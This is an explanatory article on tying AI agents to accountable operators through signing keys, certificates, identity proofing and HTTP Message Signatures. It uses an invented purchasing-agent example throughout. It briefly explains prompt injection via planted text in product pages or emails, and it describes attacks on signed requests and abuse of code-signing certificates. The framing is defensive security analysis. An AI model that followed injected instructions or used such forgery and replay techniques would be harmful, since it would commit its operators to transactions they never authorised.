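# Binding AI agents to accountable operators with signing keys

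## Agents, operators and signing keys

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by placing orders, sending messages or booking transport. A company that receives a request from an agent often cannot tell who is behind it. One proposed remedy borrows a technique that websites already use to prove who they are. The person or organisation running the agent (its operator) gives it a cryptographic key, and the agent signs each request with that key. Anyone can then check the signature and trace the request back to the operator.

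The developer is the company that built the model the agent runs on, and it may also be the operator. The principal is the party whose authority the agent exercises, often the operator but sometimes the operator's customer. The service is the party that receives the agent's request and decides whether to act on it.

### An example: Marlow Supplies

Marlow Supplies, an invented wholesaler, runs a purchasing agent on a model rented from a developer. Marlow allows the agent to spend up to 5,000 euros per order and 20,000 euros per week. The purchasing agent arranges delivery through a freight-booking agent run by a freight firm. When that second agent books a lorry for Marlow, the freight firm is its operator and Marlow is the principal.

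The purchasing agent signs a 4,800-euro order for goods that nobody at Marlow wanted. The order is within the agent's limits and the signature is valid, so the request alone gives the seller no reason to refuse it.

A seller can check a 4,800-euro order against the 5,000-euro per-order ceiling using only the order itself, but checking the weekly ceiling requires a running total. Four such orders come to 19,200 euros, and a fifth would exceed the weekly ceiling. If the agent spread the five orders over five sellers, each seller would see only a single order that met the per-order ceiling.

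### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

A key pair is two linked numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps one number secret (the signing key) and shares the other freely (the public key). In a sound scheme, nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from the public key.

A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a message and the signing key. In the usual notation, signing produces s = Sign(sk, m), where sk is the secret signing key and m is the message. To check the signature, a program runs Verify(pk, m, s), where pk is the public key, and the result is either yes or no. If someone changes the amount in Marlow's order from 4,800 to 4,900 euros after the agent has signed it, the result is no. A yes supports only the conclusion that something able to use that secret key signed exactly this message.

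A public key is only a number, so a stranger cannot tell whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement, from an issuer the stranger already trusts, that ties a public key to a name. Browsers rely on certificates whenever they open a secure web page. A certificate is about as reliable as the checks its issuer made before signing it.

A token is a string that a service, or a server acting for it, gives a program to present with later requests. An API key does a similar job but is a fixed string, rather like a password for software. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a plain "bearer" token or a static API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that gets hold of it can use it, and that people leave both in configuration files and logs. A signing key is less exposed because the agent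 sends only the signature, and the key itself can stay where it is. Some newer tokens offer similar protection because they work only when the sender also proves possession of a particular key.

Prompt injection attacks the model and requires no access to the signing key. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An outsider who plants instructions in a product page or an email may therefore get the agent to follow them as though its operator had written them. Marlow's agent would sign the resulting order itself, and the signature would be valid.

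### Authentication, authorisation and auditability

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, authorisation and auditability. Authentication confirms an entity's identity, so a seller can tell that it is dealing with Marlow's purchasing agent. Authorisation determines what that agent may do, such as place orders of up to 5,000 euros. Auditability lets all parties inspect the claims and credentials involved and verify that nobody has altered them.

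Auditability here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. An auditor could confirm that Marlow's credential was genuine and that nobody had edited the 5,000-euro limit afterwards, but still not know why the agent chose those goods. The order meets all three criteria even though it was unwanted.

The distinction does determine where a limit should be enforced. South and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to buy a flight. The user could paste credit card details into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but that works only if the model behaves reliably and nobody attacks it. They propose that the agent instead authenticate to a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces an explicit spending limit. Similarly, Marlow's model may not follow a 5,000-euro limit in the prompt, but a payment service set to reject larger orders will do so whatever the model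 produces.

Problems can also arise when an agent borrows a person's login. In one example, a physician's agent enters a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that do not specify its limitations. The portal's software treats the agent as having a physician's full capabilities and opens all the patient records, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks.

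By the summer of 2026 this sort of borrowing had become common. In a post, NIST describes people handing their personal and work credentials to agents as a pattern that creates gaps in accountability, above all in finance and health, where non-repudiation (a signer's inability to credibly deny having signed) matters. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. This is close to the signing-key scheme, but it would also allow other kinds of credentials.

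### What accountability would take

Why identify agents at all? Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, came away with that question from the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Identifying agents had been a recurring theme there, across working groups on delegated access and on the identity of running software. For the scheme at issue here the usual answer is accountability, and that asks for more than a name. An operator is accountable for an agent's action if four conditions hold:

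1. An outsider can trace the action to the operator.
2. The evidence withstands dispute, including dispute by an operator who would rather not pay.
3. The operator could have prevented the harm.
4. A consequence can reach the operator.

Identification only means tracing an agent's action to its operator. To trace the 4,800-euro order, the seller checks the signature, finds the certificate and reads Marlow's name on it. Marlow might then reply that someone stole the key, or that the seller's log is wrong. The seller would then need evidence that a sceptical third party would accept, and a valid signature is only part of that evidence.

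Prevention is the hardest of the four conditions to define. Marlow could always have avoided the loss by not running an agent, so the condition has to mean a step that Marlow could reasonably have taken while still using one. A lower limit would count. A rule that an employee approves every order might also count, although NIST warns that people whom an agent asks too often learn to click "allow" by reflex, which weakens the accountability that the approvals were meant to provide. The law sometimes drops this condition and makes a business pay for harm whether or not it could have done better, and that may be the right rule for compensating the seller. But if Marlow had no better precaution available, making it pay will not improve its precautions, and better precautions are a large part of what people hope to get from accountability.

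Marlow is a trading business with assets and a reputation to lose. A company registered last week to run one agent could hold an equally valid certificate but have no assets for a creditor to take.

Authentication and auditability, as South and colleagues define them, help with tracing and evidence. Authorisation prevents some harms by setting limits that software enforces. Consequences have to come from elsewhere, such as a court, a regulator or a platform that can exclude the operator.

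### Where the proposal came from

The idea is recent, at least for AI. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from gaps in what outsiders can find out. A user may be unable to verify whether a system has a safety certification, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The paper points to other fields that solved similar problems by identifying individual items. An aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history, and a serial number makes a product recall possible.

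They proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly each chat session. The ID would hold a unique identifier and attributes such as a record of past incidents or the name of the company running the system. If one instance created others, linked IDs could help an investigator trace a descendant back to its ancestor. They were more cautious about attaching the user's identity, because anyone who obtained that information could pass it on. Attaching it may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company uses an AI system to interface with critical infrastructure. The signing-key scheme, by contrast, centres on the operator's identity.

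Chan and colleagues also set out what it takes to trust an ID, which explains much of why signing keys are needed. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, but encrypted connections already protect against that. An attacker might also forge an ID and attribute it to someone else, but requiring the real author's digital signature would expose the forgery. Finally, an attacker might copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. A signature on the ID does not prevent this, so the ID must also be bound to what the agent sends, for example by signing every request. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the ID, because cryptography cannot show that the author is trustworthy.

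They recommended limited experimentation, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. They thought a payment interface might restrict how often agents without an ID could use it, but should still allow them access.

In January 2025, South and colleagues, including Chan, moved the focus from the agent to the act of delegation. They argued that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions it needs. They proposed doing this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use when someone lets one application access their account with another. The authorisation must be cryptographically linked to the digital identity of the person who granted it. They left the definition of a digital identity rather open, and even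 an email account would qualify, which seems too weak for a 4,800-euro dispute.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposing a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In a note to reviewers, NIST sought comments on how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to ensure non-repudiation and tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation. The request suggests that NIST did not regard these questions as settled.

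The response came to around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's conference report *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or adaptations of the old ones, with more favouring adaptation. NIST published a summary of the comments and then, on 27 October, ten design principles, presented in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and three co-authors (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity in its own right, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully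 meet every principle.

Nobody has yet built the demonstration. Galluzzo (2026) still called it "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract for a talk on 10 November. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description still to come. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.) The project is to produce a practice guide with worked implementations.

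The project's scope has also widened. Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and excluded external agents from untrusted sources. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too, which it considers harder because the business receiving a request has little or no control over the agent's identity. A seller that has never dealt with Marlow is in much the same position when it receives the purchasing agent's first order.

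## Establishing who stands behind a key

A seller that receives its first order from Marlow's purchasing agent relies on checks that somebody else made when Marlow applied for its certificate. Security engineers call these checks "identity proofing", and they use "enrolment" for the whole process of obtaining a credential.

### Enrolment step by step

Marlow's software generates a key pair and keeps the signing key. It writes a request containing the public key and the name Marlow wants on the certificate, signs the request with the new signing key, and sends it to an issuer, usually a company called a certificate authority. The issuer runs Verify(pk, request, s) with the public key from the request. A valid result shows that the applicant controls the matching signing key. Without this check, a fraudster could register someone else's public key in the fraudster's name and later claim to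 have made that party's signatures.

The issuer then has to find out whether the applicant is Marlow, which cryptography cannot establish. An employee of the issuer might look Marlow up in the company register, call a number listed there, and ask whether the applicant has authority to act for the company. If the answers are satisfactory, the issuer puts the name, the public key and an expiry date into a certificate and signs it with its own key. The seller's software already holds the issuer's public key, so it can check the certificate almost instantly, but the certificate will also pass this check if the employee made a mistake.

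### What each check establishes

The cheapest check confirms only that the applicant controls a web domain. The issuer gives the applicant a random value to publish on the website, then looks for it there. Anyone can buy a domain in minutes, so this reveals little about who owns it, but it can still help a seller that has dealt with Marlow through the same website before. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposed letting any organisation that owns a domain issue agent identities under that domain's name. The organisation would publish a file at a set address on its website, and services would have to reject its tokens if they could not find the file. This version of the proposal, an individual draft, expired on 24 November 2026.

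A check against the company register identifies a legal entity, which a seller needs in order to pursue an unpaid invoice. Extended Validation (EV) certificates require the strictest widely sold version of this check, but they do not establish that the company is solvent or even doing business.

Identity documents and biometrics identify a person. Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users* describes a commercial product in which the user scans a code for the agent, reviews what the agent may do, and confirms with a palm scan. When the agent later attempts something sensitive, such as a payment, the user gets a request to approve it with another scan. VeryAI, the vendor, says this creates an "unbreakable chain of accountability" from the agent's action to its human owner. That seems too strong for a company like Marlow, because the palm would belong to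 an employee, and Marlow's internal rules and company law determine whether that employee may commit Marlow to a purchase.

Vendors sell such products under the label "Know Your Agent", after the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks make, but the products do quite different things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one that extends customer-style verification to software and another that helps the receiving service judge from context whether a visitor is an authorised agent or a malicious bot. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) describes a third approach, in which agents generate their own identifiers and other people make public statements about those identifiers. *AI Identity* also finds that products in this market use incompatible credential formats and trust different issuers. A seller told that an agent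 has passed a "Know Your Agent" check would still need to ask what the vendor checked.

Hardware offers another route. Some security chips contain a key that the manufacturer installs and certifies, and that nobody can feasibly copy out. Drake would anchor each agent's identity to such a chip where one is available. A seller could then tell that today's order came from the same machine as last week's, but the chip identifies a device and gives the seller nobody to invoice. Drake's design accommodates human operators without requiring them. (Chips can also produce evidence about the software a machine is running, which is a separate use.)

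A decentralised identifier needs no issuer. The holder creates it from a public key and proves ownership by signing with the matching secret key (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026, *Who is the 'I' in AI?*). This shows that whoever controls the identifier today holds the same key as whoever controlled it yesterday, but it involves no identity proofing. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so their design adds a layer that ties the agent to a responsible human.

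### Which thing the key identifies

Even perfect proofing of Marlow leaves open what exactly the certificate should name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what people call a single agent is often a group of running copies that use several models. The question "which AI did it?" may therefore have several correct answers. Otsuka and colleagues separate four levels at which an agent can have an identity, which look like this at Marlow:

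| Level | What it picks out | At Marlow | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system itself | The model Marlow rents, as many other firms do | The developer retrains it |
| Agent | A configured deployment, with its instructions and tools | The purchasing agent, set up to order stock | Someone edits the configuration |
| Workload | One running process | The copy on a particular server this morning | The process stops |
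| Delegated authority | Permission from a person or organisation | Marlow's permission to buy goods | The permission expires or Marlow withdraws it |

If a key identified only the model, Marlow and any competitors using the same model would share one identity, however differently their deployments behaved. If a key identified the agent, an attacker could still use prompt injection to change what the agent does without changing its credentials. A workload credential shows that a recognised process sent the request, but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

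Of the four levels, only delegated authority leads to a party with legal standing. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as fundamentally different from the other three, since a model, a configured agent or a running process can each carry a grant of authority. The other levels are still useful. If Marlow runs 200 copies of its agent and one starts ordering the wrong goods, a seller needs only the company's name to bill it, but Marlow's engineers need to know which copy to stop. A practical certificate would probably name the company and have room for a separate copy identifier. Standards bodies have not settled this either. Flanagan reports a discussion at the November meeting about how loosely existing standards distinguish software from a particular instance of it.

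Platform keys cause more serious confusion. Suppose Marlow rents its agent from a hosting platform that runs agents for 10,000 customers and signs all their requests with one key. A seller receives a genuine order from Marlow and a fraudulent one from somebody who joined the platform with a stolen bank card. Both signatures verify under the same public key, so the seller learns only that both orders came through the platform. Blocking the key would block all 10,000 customers. The seller can find out who placed the fraudulent order only if the platform shares its records.

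The platform could add a customer number to each request before signing it. This would let sellers tell customers apart, but they would be relying on the platform to identify the customer, and Marlow could reply that it had attached the wrong number. A separate key for each customer, with a certificate in the customer's name, gives better evidence, provided the platform cannot use the key by itself. Shared credentials are common inside companies as well. According to survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

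A platform key may be enough for some purposes. A website that wants to limit traffic, or to tell a known shopping agent from a bot stealing its content, may not need to know which customer sent the request, but a seller extending credit does.

### The "Stripe, Inc" certificate

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how an issuer could follow its rules and still produce a certificate that would mislead most people. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, which was possible because the well-known payment processor of that name is a Delaware company and each state keeps its own register. He then bought an EV certificate in the new company's name. *12th December 2017* (Willison, 2017) gives the cost as $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bram.us, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that it took less than an hour of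 his time. Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's web address.

Carroll had deceived nobody and every fact in the certificate was correct, so the issuers were unsure what to do. Comodo CA (2018), which had issued the certificate, revoked it, then decided that the revocation was a mistake, apologised to Carroll and offered him a new one. GoDaddy also issued him a certificate and later withdrew it. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, complained to a Mozilla mailing list about GoDaddy's certificate. Others on the list replied that GoDaddy had complied with the rules and that company names are not unique. They disagreed about the revocation. One participant cited a rule that issuers must revoke a certificate containing "inaccurate or misleading" information, and others answered that accurate information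 about a real company did not qualify.

As a remedy, Hardeman suggested at the time that each application be published before the certificate was issued, so that other companies could object. DigiCert already compared new EV orders with its earlier ones and contacted the existing holder of a name, but Rowley and Hollebeek, writing for the company, conceded that its process for resolving disputes was not well defined. Both approaches favour whichever company registered or became famous first, which disadvantages an honest newcomer with the same name. They would also have missed a related trick that the researcher James Burton describes in *Final part of phishing with EV*. He properly registered a British company called "Identity Verified", a name that would look like a browser message in an address bar. Hunt recounts in *Extended validation certificates are dead* that browser makers eventually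 removed the company name from the address bar.

Software that receives orders from agents could avoid some of this. An EV certificate also contains the company's registration number and place of registration, which a program can compare with the seller's customer records instead of relying on the name. This works well for repeat customers. On a first order, the seller still has to decide whether this Marlow Supplies is the one with the good reputation, and a language model reading the certificate as text might be fooled as a person might.

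### Certificates behind signed malware

Carroll was making a point, and he used his own identity. The best evidence about people who want to hide their identity comes from code signing, in which software publishers sign their programs. Windows trusts signed programs more, so criminals have good reason to obtain certificates.

In 2017 Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware*, examined 111 certificates that had produced valid signatures on malware. They could not observe how criminals had obtained each certificate, so they inferred it from what else the certificate had signed. If it had also signed harmless programs, the key had probably been stolen from an honest publisher, and if it had signed only malware, someone had probably deceived the issuer. They attributed 72 certificates to theft and 27 to failed identity checks. In 22 of the 27, the applicant had impersonated an existing business,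 such as a Korean delivery company with no apparent involvement in software. The other five involved shell companies, though the researchers were less confident about these because the company directories they searched were incomplete.

A year later, *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) documented a regular trade in certificates. It identified four leading sellers on underground forums and monitored one seller's online shop for 104 days. The shop obtained a new certificate every two days on average and took $16,150 in revenue. Ordinary certificates sold for a few hundred dollars and EV certificates for a few thousand. The key for an EV certificate was held on a hardware token that prevented copying, but the seller could still transfer the key by posting the token to the buyer.

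Kozák and colleagues found that around 60% of the abused certificates they could date had signed malware within a month of issue. They thought thieves would struggle to steadily obtain such fresh certificates, and concluded that by 2017 criminals were relying mainly on certificates bought from underground vendors and less on theft. It is less clear how the vendors got certificates from the issuers. Slides on the research, OWASP's *Black Market of Code signings certs*, list shell companies and impersonation only as a hypothesis.

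The newest measurements are much larger but leave the same question mostly open. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 43,286 abused certificates, of which 23,252 came from publicly trusted issuers. (Many of the rest appeared in signatures that attackers had copied from other files or made with untrusted certificates.) They attributed 284 of the 23,252 to stolen keys, 193 to stolen company or personal identities and 125 to fake ones, leaving 22,650 unexplained. They relied mainly on the reasons that issuers publish when they revoke a certificate, but issuers had revoked only 3,309 of the 23,252 and had given a specific reason for only 598 of those. They classified an identity as fake if the name did not appear in OpenCorporates, a large company database. In a manual check of 50 companies, the database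 covered 90%, so some of the fakes may be real companies.

None of these studies gives an error rate for identity proofing, because they all start from malware and don't count the applications that issuers handled correctly in the same period. They do suggest that strict checks make a false identity more expensive but still affordable. At the 2017 underground price, an EV certificate would cost less than the goods in a single unpaid 4,800-euro order.

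Paying an issuer more does not obviously buy better checks either. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the price that the ten largest issuers charged and the number of their certificates that criminals abused, though ten is a small sample. They also found that abusers deliberately applied to issuers in countries with lax identity checks. Windows accepts certificates from any issuer on its trusted list, so the least careful issuer largely determines how hard it is to get a certificate that Windows will accept. A scheme for agents would have the same problem if sellers accepted many issuers.

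### Cheap replacement identities

A false identity is more useful if its owner can discard it and get another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem as a game in which players meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and may change their names. If players treat newcomers as well as they treat everyone else, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are also treated poorly, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

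In a simplified model, let g be the gain from cheating once, F the price of a new identity, and D what a newcomer loses through worse treatment. Leaving lawsuits aside, cheating and starting again under a new identity is profitable whenever g > F + D. If an operator can take 4,800 euros of goods without paying, and a new company with a certificate costs 200 euros, D has to exceed 4,600 euros to deter cheating. A seller could instead reduce g by asking new customers to pay in advance or by capping their first few orders at, say, 300 euros.

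Windows' SmartScreen filter warns users about programs from unknown publishers, even when the signature is valid, until the publisher has built up a record. Kozák and colleagues found one underground seller charging $400 for an ordinary certificate and $800 for one that already had a good SmartScreen reputation, so a criminal could buy that reputation for about $400 extra. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 groups of certificates in which a single holder seemed to have obtained several, under the same name or a slightly altered one (such as "AppIe", with a capital I for the l). In 315 cases, malware used these spare certificates to get around revocation.

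Friedman and Resnick considered two other remedies. One is an entry fee, which raises F directly but also keeps out honest people who cannot afford it. Drake's hardware scheme works like an entry fee, because N identities require N devices. This should hamper a spammer who needs 50,000 identities and makes a few cents from each, but it would do little to deter someone planning one large fraud, since a basic security key costs less than Carroll's company did. The draft also accepts virtual security chips, which a cloud provider creates in software, so the fee might sometimes be closer to the price of renting a server for an hour.

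The other remedy is to give each person exactly one free pseudonym that nobody can replace. Palm scans come closest to this, although people could still accept money to scan their palms for someone else. This remedy also requires someone to recognise everybody who has ever enrolled.

### Privacy and its cost in traceability

Flanagan objects that linking agents to the people behind them could expose a great deal about those people. Companies already track people from one website to another, but an agent's requests may also disclose what the person was trying to achieve and under what constraints. Her example is someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information, but if the agent presents the same identifier to each of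 them, someone might be able to put it together. Businesses have a similar worry, since suppliers that pooled Marlow's orders could see when it was running short of something and raise their prices.

Flanagan also notes that a service can often verify that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. Engineers can use this in several ways, all of which reduce traceability to some degree.

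One option is to use a different pseudonym for each service. An issuer checks Marlow once and then certifies a separate name and key pair for each seller. A seller can still recognise Marlow's agent from one order to the next, and refuse it after an unpaid bill. But two sellers comparing records cannot tell that they share a customer, so neither can act on the other's warning about Marlow. The five sellers who each received a 4,800-euro order also could not discover, even by pooling their records, that one agent had broken its 20,000-euro weekly limit. The issuer, or a payment service that sees every order, would have to keep that total. The issuer must also refuse Marlow a second pseudonym for the same seller, or replacement identities will again be easy to get.

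Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal only some of its contents. In one common design, the issuer takes each claim c, adds a random number r, computes a short fingerprint H(r, c), and signs the list of fingerprints. To reveal one claim, Marlow sends c and r, and the seller recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the signed list. Marlow could show that it is a registered European company whose agent may spend 5,000 euros per order, without giving its name. That is enough for a seller who is paid in advance, but one who delivers on credit would not know whom to pursue if Marlow failed to pay. The signed list is also the same every time, so two sellers can compare lists and tell that they are dealing with the same buyer, unless Marlow uses a fresh credential with each of them or a more elaborate kind of proof.

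Under escrow, the seller sees a pseudonym, while the issuer or a separate body holds the real name and releases it only on a court order or similar legal demand. This preserves tracing better than the alternatives, but makes it slow and expensive. A seller might well write off 4,800 euros rather than go to court in another country to learn a name. The escrow holder also becomes an attractive target for hackers, and for governments that want the names for other reasons. If a shell company passed the original check, the court order will reveal only that company's name. Drake's draft uses "escrow" differently, to mean a daily deposit of identity records that would let another organisation take over if an issuer disappeared.

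The right balance probably depends on who the operator is and who bears the risk. Marlow's name is already on a public register, and a seller that gives Marlow 30 days to pay has a strong claim to know its name. Someone whose agent prepays for a hotel room has much more to lose from being identifiable everywhere, and the hotel's booking system can usually accept the payment without any other information about them.

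## How an agent's request is signed and checked

Marlow's purchasing agent is about to order 40 office chairs from a furniture seller at 120 euros each, 4,800 euros in all. The agent has a signing key and a certificate in Marlow's name. It will send the order as an HTTP request, the format browsers and most web software use. A request has a method (GET to read something, POST to submit something), an address, labelled lines called headers, and often a body, which here contains the order.

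The agent's connection probably uses TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) explains that this may not be enough, because TLS protects one connection at a time and a request may cross several. If the seller's website sits behind a gateway, the gateway decrypts the order and could alter it before forwarding it over a new connection. A signature attached to the request can still be checked after the gateway has forwarded it. The specification, RFC 9421, is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and several schemes for signing agent traffic build on it.

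### Signing the order

The agent cannot just sign the raw bytes it sends. HTTP allows gateways to reorder headers, combine them or convert the request to another version of the protocol, and any of these would break the signature without changing the order. RFC 9421 instead has the sender and the recipient each build a short text, the signature base, from selected parts of the request. Both follow the same strict formatting rules, so they should arrive at the same text. Marlow's agent proceeds as follows:

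1. It computes a fingerprint of the body and puts it in a header called Content-Digest. RFC 9421 has no direct way to cover a body, so the fingerprint stands in for it.
2. It chooses the parts to cover, in this case the method, the seller's host name, the path and the fingerprint.
3. It adds a creation time, an expiry time, a random value for this signature only (a nonce) and an identifier for its key.
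4. It writes all this out as the signature base m and computes s = Sign(sk, m).
5. It sends the order with two extra headers. One lists the covered parts and the details from step 3, and the other contains s.

If the body is `{"item": "office chair", "quantity": 40, "total_eur": 4800}`, the signature base looks like this, with the fingerprint shortened and the last entry split over several lines:

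```
"@method": POST
"@authority": seller.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E9q...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest")
    ;created=1796115600;expires=1796115900
    ;nonce="k7Qw2mZr";keyid="marlow-purchasing"
```

The two times count seconds since the start of 1970. The agent created this signature at 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, and it expires five minutes later. The last entry repeats the list of covered parts. If an attacker deleted the fingerprint from the list, the seller would build a different text, and the signature would not match it.

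### Checking the order

The seller's software first checks that the list of covered parts includes everything the seller requires. It then finds Marlow's public key, rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, and runs Verify(pk, m, s). It must also compute the body's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the header. The signature covers the fingerprint in the header, not the body itself, so an altered body will pass if the seller skips this comparison.

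The seller then checks the time and the nonce. RFC 9421 treats the expiry time as a hint from the signer, and a cautious seller may refuse a signature before that time. The signer also supplies the creation time, so a seller can reject an order dated a week ago, but the signature does not prove that Marlow's agent signed at 09:00.

A seller that has dealt with Marlow before may have Marlow's public key on file. Otherwise, the seller needs a way to find it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adds a header called Signature-Agent, which contains a web address where the signer publishes its keys. The seller fetches the keys from that address on the first request and keeps a copy for later ones.

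The fetch may fail because Marlow's web server is down. An August version of the draft by Meunier and Major advises services to distinguish a signature that fails the check from one they could not check. The seller might hold back the chairs in both cases, but only a failed check gives it reason to suspect tampering.

The seller can also sign its reply. RFC 9421 lets a reply's signature cover parts of the request that prompted it, including the fingerprint of the request's body. Marlow would then have evidence that the seller received an order for 40 chairs at 4,800 euros and accepted it. This works only if Marlow's agent included a fingerprint in its request.

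### Valid signatures that can still mislead

If the agent signs the method, host name and path but not the fingerprint, a gateway can change 4,800 euros to 4,900 and the signature will still verify, because the amount is not part of the signed text. The draft from Meunier and Major does not require a fingerprint, on the grounds that most automated traffic only reads pages and that computing one would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise stream.

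The draft's minimum is weaker still, because the signature may cover only the host name and the Signature-Agent address. Meunier and Major warn that such a signature is valid for any method, path or body at that host until it expires. If Marlow's agent looks up the price of a chair, anyone who sees the request can attach its signature to an order for 40 chairs at the same host. The draft recommends covering more of the request but doesn't require it.

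A signature that doesn't cover the order's body also can't settle a dispute over what was ordered. The seller receives the signature, so a dishonest seller could attach it to an order it wrote itself. Marlow could fairly argue that the signature shows only that its agent contacted the seller that morning. A purchase order therefore needs a signature over its body, even if a price check does not.

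In a replay attack, someone resends a signed order without changing it. For example, someone at the company running the seller's gateway could copy the order and send it again two minutes later. The signature is still valid and has not expired, so a seller that checks only the signature and the time will ship 80 chairs and bill Marlow for 9,600 euros. The seller can prevent this by remembering each nonce until its signature expires and refusing any order that reuses one.

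The number of nonces a seller must store depends on how long signatures last. At 100 signed requests per second, a seller must store 30,000 nonces if signatures last five minutes, but 8.64 million if they last 24 hours, the longest expiry that Meunier and Major recommend. A large seller's servers must also share the list, or one server may accept a copied request that another has refused. The August draft said that agents should put a unique nonce in every signature. The September version drops that advice and refers readers to RFC 9421, although a service can still ask for a nonce.

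A nonce does not catch every duplicate, however. If the seller's first reply gets lost, Marlow's software may sign the order again with a new nonce, and the seller would see two valid orders. An order number inside the signed body solves this, because the seller can refuse to fill the same order number twice.

The third problem is a valid signature from the wrong key. Anyone can generate a key pair, write "Marlow Supplies" on an order and sign it. Verify returns yes because the signature matches the public key the sender supplied. RFC 9421 requires the check to fail if the recipient does not know or trust the key for that request, but a programmer who tests only whether a library function returned yes could miss this.

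Meunier and Major describe a subtler version of the same mistake. A fraudster publishes a key at their own address and sends the seller a harmless request, and the seller's software stores the key under its identifier. The fraudster then signs an order with that key but gives Marlow's address in the Signature-Agent header. If the software looks up keys by identifier alone, it finds the fraudster's key, accepts the signature and attributes the order to Marlow. Marlow cannot detect this, because the seller never contacts its server. The draft therefore requires services to look up the address and the key together.

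### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Many services accept a bearer token instead of a signed request, so anyone who found Marlow's token in the seller's logs could place orders as Marlow until the token expired.

Using a proof-of-possession token also requires the signing key. In DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023, the agent generates a key pair and, when it requests a token, proves that it holds the signing key. The server that issues the token ties it to a fingerprint of the public key. With every request, the agent sends the token and a small signed proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The seller checks the proof's signature and confirms that the signing key matches the public key tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce a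 new proof without the signing key.

DPoP protects the token but not the order, because its proof leaves out the request body. A gateway could still change 4,800 euros to 4,900. A July 2026 IETF draft would use HTTP Message Signatures to bind tokens to keys. In principle, one signature could then both prove possession of the key and protect the amount.

If an agent computes one signature and attaches it to a thousand requests, the signature works like a bearer token, and anyone who sees it can reuse it. Meunier and Major advise against this, but they allow a busy service to check one signature and then issue a session credential for later requests. This saves computing time but makes theft and replay possible again. It also weakens the evidence. If the agent signs when it starts browsing and places the order 20 minutes later under the session credential, Marlow's signature is on the first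 page view and not on the order.

RFC 9421 also permits a "signature" made with a secret that both sides share. This is fast and detects tampering, but the seller could have made the signature as easily as Marlow. Meunier and Major forbid it because this breaks non-repudiation.

### Systems that sign agent traffic

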